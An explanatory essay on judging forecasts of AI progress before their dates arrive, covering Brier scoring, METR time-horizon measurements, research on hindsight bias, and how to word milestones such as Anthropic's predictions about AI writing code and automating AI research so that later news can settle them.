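# Testing a forecast of AI progress against news that has already happened

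## What can news tell us about a forecast whose date has not come?

A forecast of AI progress is a claim about what AI will be able to do, or what it will have changed, by some future date. Governments, companies and researchers plan around such forecasts, and many of the important ones concern dates decades away. New models, test results and reports of how people use AI come out every month, so anyone who made a forecast in 2023 or 2025 can compare it with some of the evidence long before its date.

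A complete forecast includes an outcome, a date and a probability. Forecasters can fix any two and estimate the third. Surveys often fix the probability at 50% and ask for the date, while other forecasters fix the date and give the range of results they expect.

The outcome causes the most trouble. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, but definitions vary, and the choice of definition can move a date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes definitions that range from doing most economically valuable work to automating nearly all of AI research. It also reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every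 task by 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, although the two events sound much the same. Part of the difference is that a capability can exist in a laboratory well before firms deploy it, and firms can deploy it well before the economy changes. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

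### Why the final date is a poor test

Waiting for a forecast's date to arrive works badly as a test of AI forecasts, because dates such as 2047 are a long way off and people need to decide now whether to trust a forecaster. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record on AGI, because AGI has not arrived.

Waiting also helps little when the date is close, because one outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability was right. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance. If it happens, that doesn't show 60% was right, since 90% would have looked better and 99% better still. If it doesn't happen, that doesn't prove the forecaster wrong, since the forecast gave that outcome a 40% chance.

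Judging probabilities takes many outcomes. A forecaster has good calibration if events given 60% happen about 60% of the time, events given 90% about 90% of the time, and so on. The Brier score combines calibration with how informative the forecasts are. It is the average squared difference between the probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible score is 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

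Take a cautious forecaster who says 60% and a bold one who says 90%. The event happens. The cautious forecaster scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the bold one (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, so the bold one looks far better. Now give both of them ten such questions, with the same answers each time, and let six of the ten events happen. The cautious forecaster averages (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. The bold one averages (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. The order has flipped, and anyone who stopped after one question would have picked the wrong person. (The cautious forecaster, though perfectly calibrated here, barely beats the 0.25 of constant coin-flipping. Calibration is not the same as knowing much.)

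AGI would arrive only once, so forecasters can't test themselves repeatedly on its arrival. They can test themselves on milestones along the way, which are concrete events or levels of performance, named in advance, whose occurrence other people can check. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on questions that can be answered within six to 24 months.

### The measurements behind the news

Many AI milestones refer to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Benchmarks become less useful as systems improve. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, and its successor GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Sarma and colleagues note that many leading models then scored in the high 80s, so their scores hardly distinguished them.

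Time horizon is meant to be a measure that stays useful for longer before AI systems reach the top of the scale. An AI's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs an AI agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human times and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and finds that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

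A two-hour horizon means that the AI has an even chance of success, on average, on tasks that take a person two hours. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person, and its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

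Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work, so an uplift of 2 means the work takes half the time. It can fall below 1, as it did in a 2025 METR trial described by Sarma and colleagues, in which experienced developers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, and a November 2026 METR study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the developer Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the trial is still a good reason not to treat people's impressions of their own speed as measurements.

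### Three questions to put to the news

Before a forecast's date comes, present news can answer three separate questions about it.

News can show whether a named milestone has happened. Answering yes or no requires a rule for what counts, preferably one set before the event.

*Is progress ahead of or behind the predicted schedule?* Here the forecaster needs a path as well as an endpoint, and the answer can come while every milestone is still outstanding. (For scenarios with many predictions, graders sometimes express it as a pace multiplier, actual speed divided by predicted speed.)

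The earlier-self test is whether the forecaster, when they made the forecast, would have recognised this news as what they predicted. It concerns what they meant, which they may have worded badly. Asking them today is not enough because of hindsight bias: once people know an outcome, they tend to overstate how far they expected it.

One forecast shows how progress can depart from the expected schedule before the milestone is reached. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, predicted the longest 50% time horizon any model would have on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then led at about five hours. Cotra's median prediction was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6.

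The 12-hour figure was still below the forecast's median of 24 hours for the end of 2026. But growth at a steady rate from five hours in late November, when Opus 4.5 came out, to 24 hours at the end of 2026 would give roughly seven hours in early February and 12 only in July, so progress looked about five months ahead of the forecast. Cotra judged the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

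The 95% confidence interval on the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the seven hours expected of a model on schedule. Cotra did not take the estimate literally and also relied on the raw results, in which Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Later news supports the direction of the revision more than its size. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives the result as about one human work week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If a work week is 40 hours, that is well above the median of Cotra's January forecast, at its 80th percentile, and far short of 100 hours.

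### One forecast, three answers

Suppose that in April 2025 someone gives a 60% chance that AI will do a software engineer's day of work unaided by the end of 2026. It is now early December 2026, and the forecast has a few weeks left to run.

Whether the milestone has happened depends on the rule for judging it. Suppose the forecaster had added that the prediction comes true when METR puts some model's 50% time horizon at eight hours or more. By that rule, the milestone has happened. A strict judge might have hesitated in February, since the interval around Opus 4.6's 12 hours extended below eight, but by November there was little room for doubt. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons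 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing 40 hours by 2.3 leaves about 17, still about twice the eight-hour threshold.

Progress is ahead of schedule, assuming the forecaster was extending the trend that Kwa and colleagues had found. Starting from 110 minutes in April 2025 and doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours around July 2026, about 12 hours by November 2026, and 40 hours only in November 2027. The actual horizon reached 40 hours about a year earlier. Faisal gives the recent doubling time as 3.6 months, about half of what the forecaster assumed. Doubling times are also more robust than the horizons themselves, changing by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. An error that inflates every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the rate of growth.

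The answer to the earlier-self test can still be "no". Suppose the forecaster wrote a note in April 2025 describing the agent they had in mind. It would take over whatever an engineer at an ordinary company would have done on a given day, including work with half-documented code and vague requests, and nobody would have to steer it. If the forecaster had seen the news of November 2026 when they wrote that note, they might not have agreed that it matched their description.

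An eight-hour horizon probably does not mean that AI can do a day's work unaided, and METR itself warns against reading it that way. Its tasks are self-contained and mostly scored by machine, and the human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than an engineer who knows the code. Reports from real work also suggest that AI falls short. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks delegated by staff that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the intern works on well-defined tasks under human direction, while the forecast said "unaided".

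However, research at OpenAI is not ordinary software engineering, and some of the tasks that staff hand over may be impossible for anyone. The size of the gap between test tasks and real work is also disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and estimates that the benchmark-based figures are 33 times those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those from Google's. These ratios are rough because they depend on Naam's own conversion of a general capability index into METR hours. We can be much more confident that a gap exists, since METR's researchers have found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

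A different forecaster could have written the same sentence and meant that AI could turn a clear specification for a day's programming work into a working program. By February 2026, as Planned Obsolescence describes, agents were already building things like a web browser or a C compiler from very precise specifications. The results were imperfect, but projects of that size would take a person weeks or months. Going by what they meant when they wrote it, this forecaster would have said the prediction had come true early.

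The score also depends on which reading we use. Under the eight-hour rule, the 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16. If we go by the note about the ordinary Tuesday instead, and nothing changes before December 31, it gets 0.36.

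## Why is memory a poor record of what a forecaster expected?

The earlier-self test depends on what a forecaster expected on the day of the forecast, and the easiest way to find that out is to ask them. Since 1972, psychologists have studied how well this works. That year, two researchers in Israel used Richard Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow as test events because the visits had fixed dates and uncertain results.

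In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes for each of Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the two superpowers agreeing on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and six months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to recall those probabilities. Students who had forgotten a number were to give the one they would have chosen just before the trip. The researchers asked which events the students believed had happened only afterwards.

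For events that happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, compared with the roughly 50% expected if memory errors were random. For events that students believed had not happened, only 57% erred downward, hardly more than chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people take less notice of things that fail to happen. This is a worry for AI forecasts too, because journalists report new records but usually not deadlines that pass without the predicted event.

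These shares count people and leave open how far their memories moved. Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical answers, in percent:

Event believed to have happened: remembered = 54 + 0.37 × original

Event believed not to have happened: remembered = 7 + 0.63 × original

So a student who had given an event 30% would typically remember about 65% if it happened and about 26% if it didn't. The 65% figure is rough, because few events that students thought unlikely took place. Still, an error of that size would make a forecaster's record look much better. If the event happens, the original forecast of 30% has a Brier score of 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, while the remembered 65% scores 0.12.

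The students also forgot how often they had been surprised. By their own account, 10% of the events they had originally called impossible happened, as did 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But going by the probabilities they remembered giving, almost nothing they had rated below 30% had happened. The remembered probabilities therefore no longer showed that the students had been overconfident about unlikely events.

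### Knowing the result changes how the evidence looks

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on people who had no forecast of their own to recall. They read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. Some were not told which outcome occurred. The others read an extra sentence saying that one of the four had occurred, and for most of them that sentence was false.

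Readers without the extra sentence put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, and those who believed the British had won put it at 57.2%. Across all the stories, announcing an outcome raised the probability readers gave it by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff then told new readers to answer as they would have if they had not known the result, and the rise was still 9.2 points. When he asked people to guess the answers of other students who did not know the result, the rise was still 8.7 points.

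The announced result also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp setbacks. Readers who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Anyone who rereads the AI news of 2023 today has the same difficulty, because the results that led to further progress stand out and it is hard to see how they looked among all the others.

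It can be reasonable to change your mind after the event. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. We draw four balls, putting each one back, and get two of each colour, so we give blue a 50% chance on the fifth draw. The fifth ball is blue. We should now think the chance of blue was higher than 50% all along (about 57%, if every mix was equally plausible at the start), but we can't claim to have said 57% before the draw. Similarly, a forecaster who sees AI pass a milestone early can decide that the field was moving faster in 2025 than they had realised, as long as they leave their 2025 forecast as it was.

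### How large the bias is

Reviews of the research find that hindsight bias is real but modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a similar effect of 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a random person who knew the outcome would give it a higher probability than a random person who didn't about 61% of the time. Both reviews found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, so the bias for real events may be smaller than these averages.

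Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of 0.12. Both teams repeated the experiment in which readers try to ignore a result. Neither tested how well people recall their own forecasts, which is closer to what an AI forecaster has to do. I therefore trust the direction of the Nixon result more than its size, especially as it came from little more than a hundred students.

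AI forecasters may also have to remember what they expected years ago, and *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the field by Roese and Vohs (2012), reports that the bias grows with time. In one experiment it describes, people watched or read about a sequence of events, gave probabilities as it unfolded, and later tried to recall those probabilities. They remembered correctly how their confidence had risen, but placed each rise too early. The sequences lasted less than a minute, but if the same thing happens over years, someone who came to expect fast AI progress during 2025 will sincerely remember having expected it in 2024.

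### "Almost happened" and "right but early"

Forecasters who were wrong have other ways to protect their record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades, and in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) described how they explained their failures. Many said the predicted outcome had almost happened. For example, some experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to hold on to power pointed out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had come close to succeeding. Others said they were right but early. Experts also blamed an outside shock that nobody could have foreseen, or said the conditions attached to their forecast had never been met.

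The forecaster who gave 60% to AI doing an engineer's day of work by the end of 2026 could use either of the first two excuses. If we judge the forecast by the note about an ordinary engineer's work, and no such agent exists by December 31, the forecaster can say that it almost happened, since METR's estimates passed eight hours in February, or that it will happen in 2027, so they were right but early.

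Someone who expected slow progress can do the same. If they had predicted that no model would reach eight hours before 2028, they could say the forecast almost held, because the interval around February's 12-hour estimate extended below eight. They could also say the slowdown is still coming and they were only early.

Such excuses are sometimes valid, since a forecast that misses by two months is better than one that misses by ten years. But the experts used them unevenly, which shows bias. In a 1998 paper subtitled *I Was Not Almost Wrong but I Was Almost Right*, Tetlock reported that experts whose forecasts had failed readily saw how close the other result had been, while those whose forecasts had succeeded seldom thought that they had nearly failed. A forecaster who excuses a miss by saying that the event "almost happened" should therefore be willing to go through their successes and mark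 the ones that were just as close.

Hindsight bias leads forecasters to remember being more confident than they were in forecasts that came true. When a forecast fails, they remember the number well enough but use these excuses to argue that it should hardly count. Someone who does both will see almost any news as support for their view of AI.

### Would the opposite have surprised you?

Richards Heuer, who spent much of his career at the CIA, proposed a practical remedy for people who judge intelligence work. His 1978 article, which the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) republished as a book chapter, offers a question for each of three groups. Analysts reviewing their own estimates should ask: "If the opposite outcome had occurred, would I have been surprised?" People who read intelligence reports should ask whether they would have believed a report that reached the opposite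 conclusion. Overseers investigating a failure should ask whether the opposite outcome would have been predictable from the information available at the time.

Heuer describes an experiment on readers' feeling that a report told them nothing new. People saw factual questions with the correct answers marked and had to respond as if they had not seen the answers. In one run, they were more confident in the correct answer than they plausibly would have been without seeing it on 19 of 25 questions, and in another run on 20 of 25. People who read a report about a new AI system and feel that they expected everything in it may be making the same mistake.

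All three questions ask the person to imagine different news and notice their reaction, because asking "what did you expect?" can lead people to answer with what happened. Suppose our forecaster now remembers being nearly certain that AI would pass the eight-hour mark. They should ask how they would have reacted if the best horizon in November 2026 had been only three hours. If they would have been a little disappointed but not astonished, they were never nearly certain, and something like 60% is more believable.

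Heuer's questions are a precursor of the earlier-self test, because both use an imagined reaction to news as evidence of an expectation that the person can no longer observe directly. Heuer's analyst imagines how they would react now if the news had been different. The earlier-self test involves imagining how the person who made the forecast would have reacted at the time if shown the actual news.

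Heuer said only that the questions may help, and he did not test them. He made a small attempt to check for the underlying bias in analysts by asking several who had put numerical probabilities on events to recall those numbers. The results tended in the same direction as those of the student experiments but were not clear-cut. He had trouble finding suitable cases because CIA estimates rarely included numbers and it was often impossible to say whether the event had occurred.

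Knowledge gained since a forecast makes it harder to imagine what one would have expected at the time. Thane (2025), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, tried to judge Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario "What 2026 Looks Like" to decide how seriously to take a newer one, *AI 2027*. The old scenario seemed strikingly prescient and the new one rather ordinary, but in 2021 Thane had barely known how deep learning worked. Thane therefore asked whether they would have found the old scenario just as ordinary if they had been as immersed in the field in 2021 as they were by 2025.

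The forecast deserves less credit if well-informed people already expected most of it in 2021. Kokotajlo's advantage would then have been mainly that he paid attention to a subject few others followed, and it would be smaller now that many people follow it. In reply, Kokotajlo guessed that two-thirds of the contrast came from how much Thane had learned since 2021 and one-third from the greater caution of *AI 2027*. He also said that paying attention to neglected things and then extrapolating simply is, in his experience, the best way to make unusually good predictions. He recalled that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had thought the scenario about right, but this is itself a memory from four years earlier. Messages or comments they wrote in 2021 would be better evidence.

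### Which remedies work

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at the field, concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it. Heuer's chapter mentions a group that heard about the earlier experiments and tried to compensate for the bias, but failed.

Considering the opposite, which means explaining how an outcome that did not occur could have occurred, has more support. Roese and Vohs call it consistently effective. In one study they describe, physicians read about a patient's symptoms, considered several diagnoses and learned which was correct. Those who had to give a reason for each diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. But Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce the bias did not, on the whole, report smaller effects. Both findings can be true if the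 average mixes a method that helps with others that don't, but they give little reason to expect the method to do more than partly reduce the bias.

Roese and Vohs advise considering only two or three alternatives to what happened, because people who struggle to think of more may take the difficulty as a sign that the actual result was inevitable. Someone reviewing the AI progress of 2026 might explain how a shortage of chips or disappointing returns from larger training runs could have slowed it, then stop.

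It is unclear whether expertise reduces hindsight bias. The 1991 review linked expertise to a smaller bias, but the 2004 review, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. Roese and Vohs think expertise helps where feedback is frequent and clear, as in weather forecasting, but people who forecast AGI get almost no feedback.

A written record is the most dependable remedy for false memories of one's own forecasts, but only if the forecaster consults it. The students in the Nixon study had written down their forecasts but did not have them at hand when they tried to recall them. Fischhoff and Beyth compared these students with others who had made no forecasts and had to reconstruct what they would have said. The two groups were biased to about the same degree, so writing down a forecast does little to protect the memory of it.

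Heuer wrote that people may remember a precise judgment for a while but apparently cannot reconstruct how they were thinking. A number in a file doesn't preserve that reasoning either, so our forecaster's record should include the note about the engineer's working day as well as the 60%. It could also include two reasons why the forecast might fail, written in April 2025, when failure was still easy to imagine.

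## How should a milestone be written so that later news can settle it?

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that within three to six months we would be in a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". Seven months later he told an interviewer that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Reporters at The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about the forecast. Claude graded it F because it estimated that AI had generated only 20% to 25% of the code that reaches production.

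Amodei and Claude were grading different forecasts, since the original sentence doesn't fix whose code counts. For a stranger to settle a milestone, it has to specify the task, the conditions (which tools, how much human help, what cost), the threshold, the evidence that counts, the date, the forecaster's probability and the judge. Amodei gave a threshold and a rough date. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety nonprofit, worked out most of the rest in October 2025, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

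### Rewriting "90 percent of the code"

"The code" could mean all the world's software or only Anthropic's. Greenblatt chose Anthropic's, which is more favorable to Amodei. He also had to decide which of Anthropic's code to count, because engineers write some scripts that they run once and throw away. He thought AI's share of all useful code was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but he put its share of merged code, which engineers add to a codebase that others use, at about 50%. He settled on merged code because that is what people usually mean by how much code someone has written.

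Amodei was fairly clear about how much human help his forecast allows, saying that programmers would still specify what a program is for and make the main design decisions. In other milestones, such conditions can decide the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes agents that worked on an open problem in AI safety. They closed 97% of a performance gap, after two human researchers had closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. This result would meet the milestone "AI outperforms researchers on an open problem", but not if the milestone also required AI to choose the problem.

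The threshold needs to specify the group being measured as well as a number. Some teams at Anthropic had reached 90% by October 2025, but the company's average was far lower. As evidence, Greenblatt trusts precise statements in a system card (the technical document a company publishes with a new model) much more than an executive's interview remarks.

Amodei gave no probability. Greenblatt read "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months, which he thought implied roughly a 65% chance within six. With a judge added, the milestone might read:

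> In September 2025, AI will write at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic merges into its shared codebases, averaged over the whole company and excluding training data. People may specify and review the work. If Anthropic publishes a figure and its method, that figure settles the question. If it hasn't done so by the end of 2025, a named outsider decides after talking to staff. The forecast probability is 65%.

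Greenblatt in effect acted as the outsider, and by his estimate of 50% the forecast failed. Its Brier score is 0.42, worse than a coin flip's. He guessed that the true figure would be nine to 15 months from the original prediction, or between December 2025 and June 2026.

That guess looks reasonable, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. Nolan (2026), in *Engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported in January that the head of Anthropic's coding tool had written no code himself for more than two months, but one engineer's experience doesn't establish the company's average. Anthropic's own figure for May 2026 is that Claude wrote "more than 80%" of merged code, which could be 81% or 95%. Amodei had also said that by March 2026 we "may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all code, but no evidence could prove that false because he said "may".

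Even a perfectly worded version of this milestone would be a poor measure of how useful AI is. Greenblatt points out that AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value, so AI's share of the lines can rise much faster than an engineer's real output. In autumn 2025, AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's merged code, but staff there said it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

### Which milestones separate rival views?

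A useful milestone is an event that one side of a dispute expects and the other does not. By late 2025, someone who expected AI to overtake Nobel laureates in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2035 could both have predicted that AI would soon write most code at AI companies. Neither would have learned much about the other's view from seeing that happen.

In a 2020 article for *MIT Technology Review*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who doubts that AI threatens civilisation, proposed some early warning signs, which he called canaries. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, AI that formulates its own learning problems, and limited versions of the Turing test. These signs lack most of the parts of a milestone. For example, driverless taxis already carry passengers in some cities, but whether they count as "fully self-driving" depends on the weather, roads and remote help that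 Etzioni would allow.

Canaries also depend on a theory of how AI will develop. AI could automate most of AI research without ever learning to drive, in which case the absence of self-driving cars would have been falsely reassuring. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a less arbitrary way to choose canaries. Experts list milestones on the way to an outcome, then work together to map which milestones depend on which others. The milestones that several others depend on become the canaries. Because the map lays out the theory, other people can dispute a particular dependency. The map still relies on the experts' beliefs about how AI will develop, and it does not show how much a forecast should change when a canary milestone is reached.

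In the Forecasting Research Institute's "conditional trees", forecasters estimate the probability of a distant outcome, then estimate it again assuming a nearer event happens and assuming it doesn't. The best questions are those whose answers would change the forecast most on average, with each change weighted by how likely that answer is.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 6% chance to a dramatic outcome and would raise it to 15% if a certain milestone occurred. If the milestone has a 10% chance, the forecast should fall to 5% when it doesn't occur, since 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6. The average shift is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 percentage points. A question with even odds that would move the forecast only to 6.5% or 5.5% has an average shift of half a point. The unlikely milestone is the better question because its average shift is more than three times as large.

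The 6% and the 15% are Greenblatt's real numbers for "powerful AI" (the 10% is invented).

### Working backwards from "powerful AI"

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In an earlier essay, Amodei had described AI that works on its own for days or weeks, with millions of copies each running at 10 to 100 times human speed.

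This is vivid but hard to judge. Greenblatt set out to make it falsifiable in late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He inferred that such a system could do three kinds of work with practically no human help:

- AI research and development, at least as fast as people would manage it
- the remote part of scientific research at any given company, in most relevant fields
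- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

The prediction has failed if AI obviously still can't do these three things by the start of July 2027. Greenblatt reads "early 2027" as the first four months of the year, so this cut-off allows two extra months. He thinks the automation of AI research is the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people inside the AI companies.

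Anthropic's statements left the probability unclear. One used the words "we expect", and in another the company wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt assumed they meant a probability of about 50%, and his own estimate was 6%.

He didn't want to wait until July 2027 to find out who was right, but Anthropic had published almost no intermediate predictions, so he derived some. He started with the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI reaches this level around September 2027, and judged that October 2025 in reality matched June 2025 in the scenario. That left 27 months of the scenario to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so he shortened every interval to about 60% of its length. The steps concern research engineers, who build and run the software behind AI experiments.

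| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes | Another sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day of human work | People write very little code by hand |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks | AI can write production-ready software to run a large model on an unfamiliar chip |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months | With some management, AI can do a junior research engineer's job |
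| December 2026 | Full automation | Practically all | Shortly before, AI can rewrite the compiler for the Rust language from scratch, with similar performance |

Greenblatt himself expected progress three to four times slower, so that December 2026 would look roughly like the March row. The steps are good tests because the two views already differed widely by June. The steps' weakness is that Anthropic never endorsed them and they assume fairly smooth progress. Someone who expected a sudden breakthrough in early 2027 could miss every step and still be right about the endpoint.

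### How the steps compare with the evidence

Greenblatt guessed that AI's time horizon on a company's internal engineering work is about half its horizon on METR's test tasks. Halving METR's February estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 gives six hours. Anthropic's staff were already using a stronger model, Mythos Preview, in March. METR reported "at least" 16 hours for that model, which gives at least eight. The March step therefore arrived about on time.

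The June step was not met. It required AI to do two weeks of work, or 80 working hours, which would need a METR horizon of 160 hours. In November, METR measured a horizon of roughly a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra, which converts to about 20 hours of internal work. The companies' unreleased models may do better, but even if AI did as well on internal work as on METR's tasks, 40 hours would be only half of what the June step required, and five months late. The September step, which required "many months" of work, is even further off.

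The steps refer to tasks drawn at random from a company's work, which matters a great deal because AI can do much better on easily tested projects than on others. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in early 2026, Greenblatt reports that AI did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work, almost on its own, on each of two software projects where it could write tests and keep correcting its mistakes against them. He had expected horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, but now thought the factor was around 20. A forecaster who had written only "AI completes projects that take months" could have declared success in March. The Rust compiler is also an easily tested project, so that sign may well appear long before AI can do the rest of an engineer's job.

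The speed-up of engineers is much harder to judge, because no one measures it directly. Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

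A different approach starts from the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with the analysis, converts this into an overall speed-up with a standard economic model:

U = M^β

U is the researcher's uplift, M is the factor by which code output increased, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.83. This result hardly changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. But AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for that lowers the simple estimate to about 2.1. Kwa's central guess is 2.5.

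For the first quarter, when output was 5.8 times the baseline, the same formula gives 2.4, or 1.8 after the correction for length. So the evidence fits Greenblatt's 1.8 for March and comes close to his "almost 3" for June. It can't settle either figure, because research engineers probably spend more of their time coding than the researchers in Kwa's model, which would make their speed-up larger.

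### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about September comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

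The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

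This is faster than Greenblatt expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But the September step concerns engineers, and overall progress also depends on computing power, so if progress has doubled, people's work has sped up by more than a factor of two, and how much more depends on the model. In one of Greenblatt's formulas, which Kwa quotes, the speed-up of progress equals the speed-up of labour to the power 0.55, so labour must speed up 3.5 times for progress to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives labour a similar weight but also accounts for new ideas getting harder to find as research speeds up, and estimates that labour must speed up roughly ten times. Staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

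The required speed-up of five lies between 3.5 and ten, so public evidence can't show whether engineers reached it. METR's uncertainty about the true acceleration makes it even harder to tell, because the first formula gives a labour speed-up of 1.6 if the acceleration is 1.3 and more than seven if it is 3.

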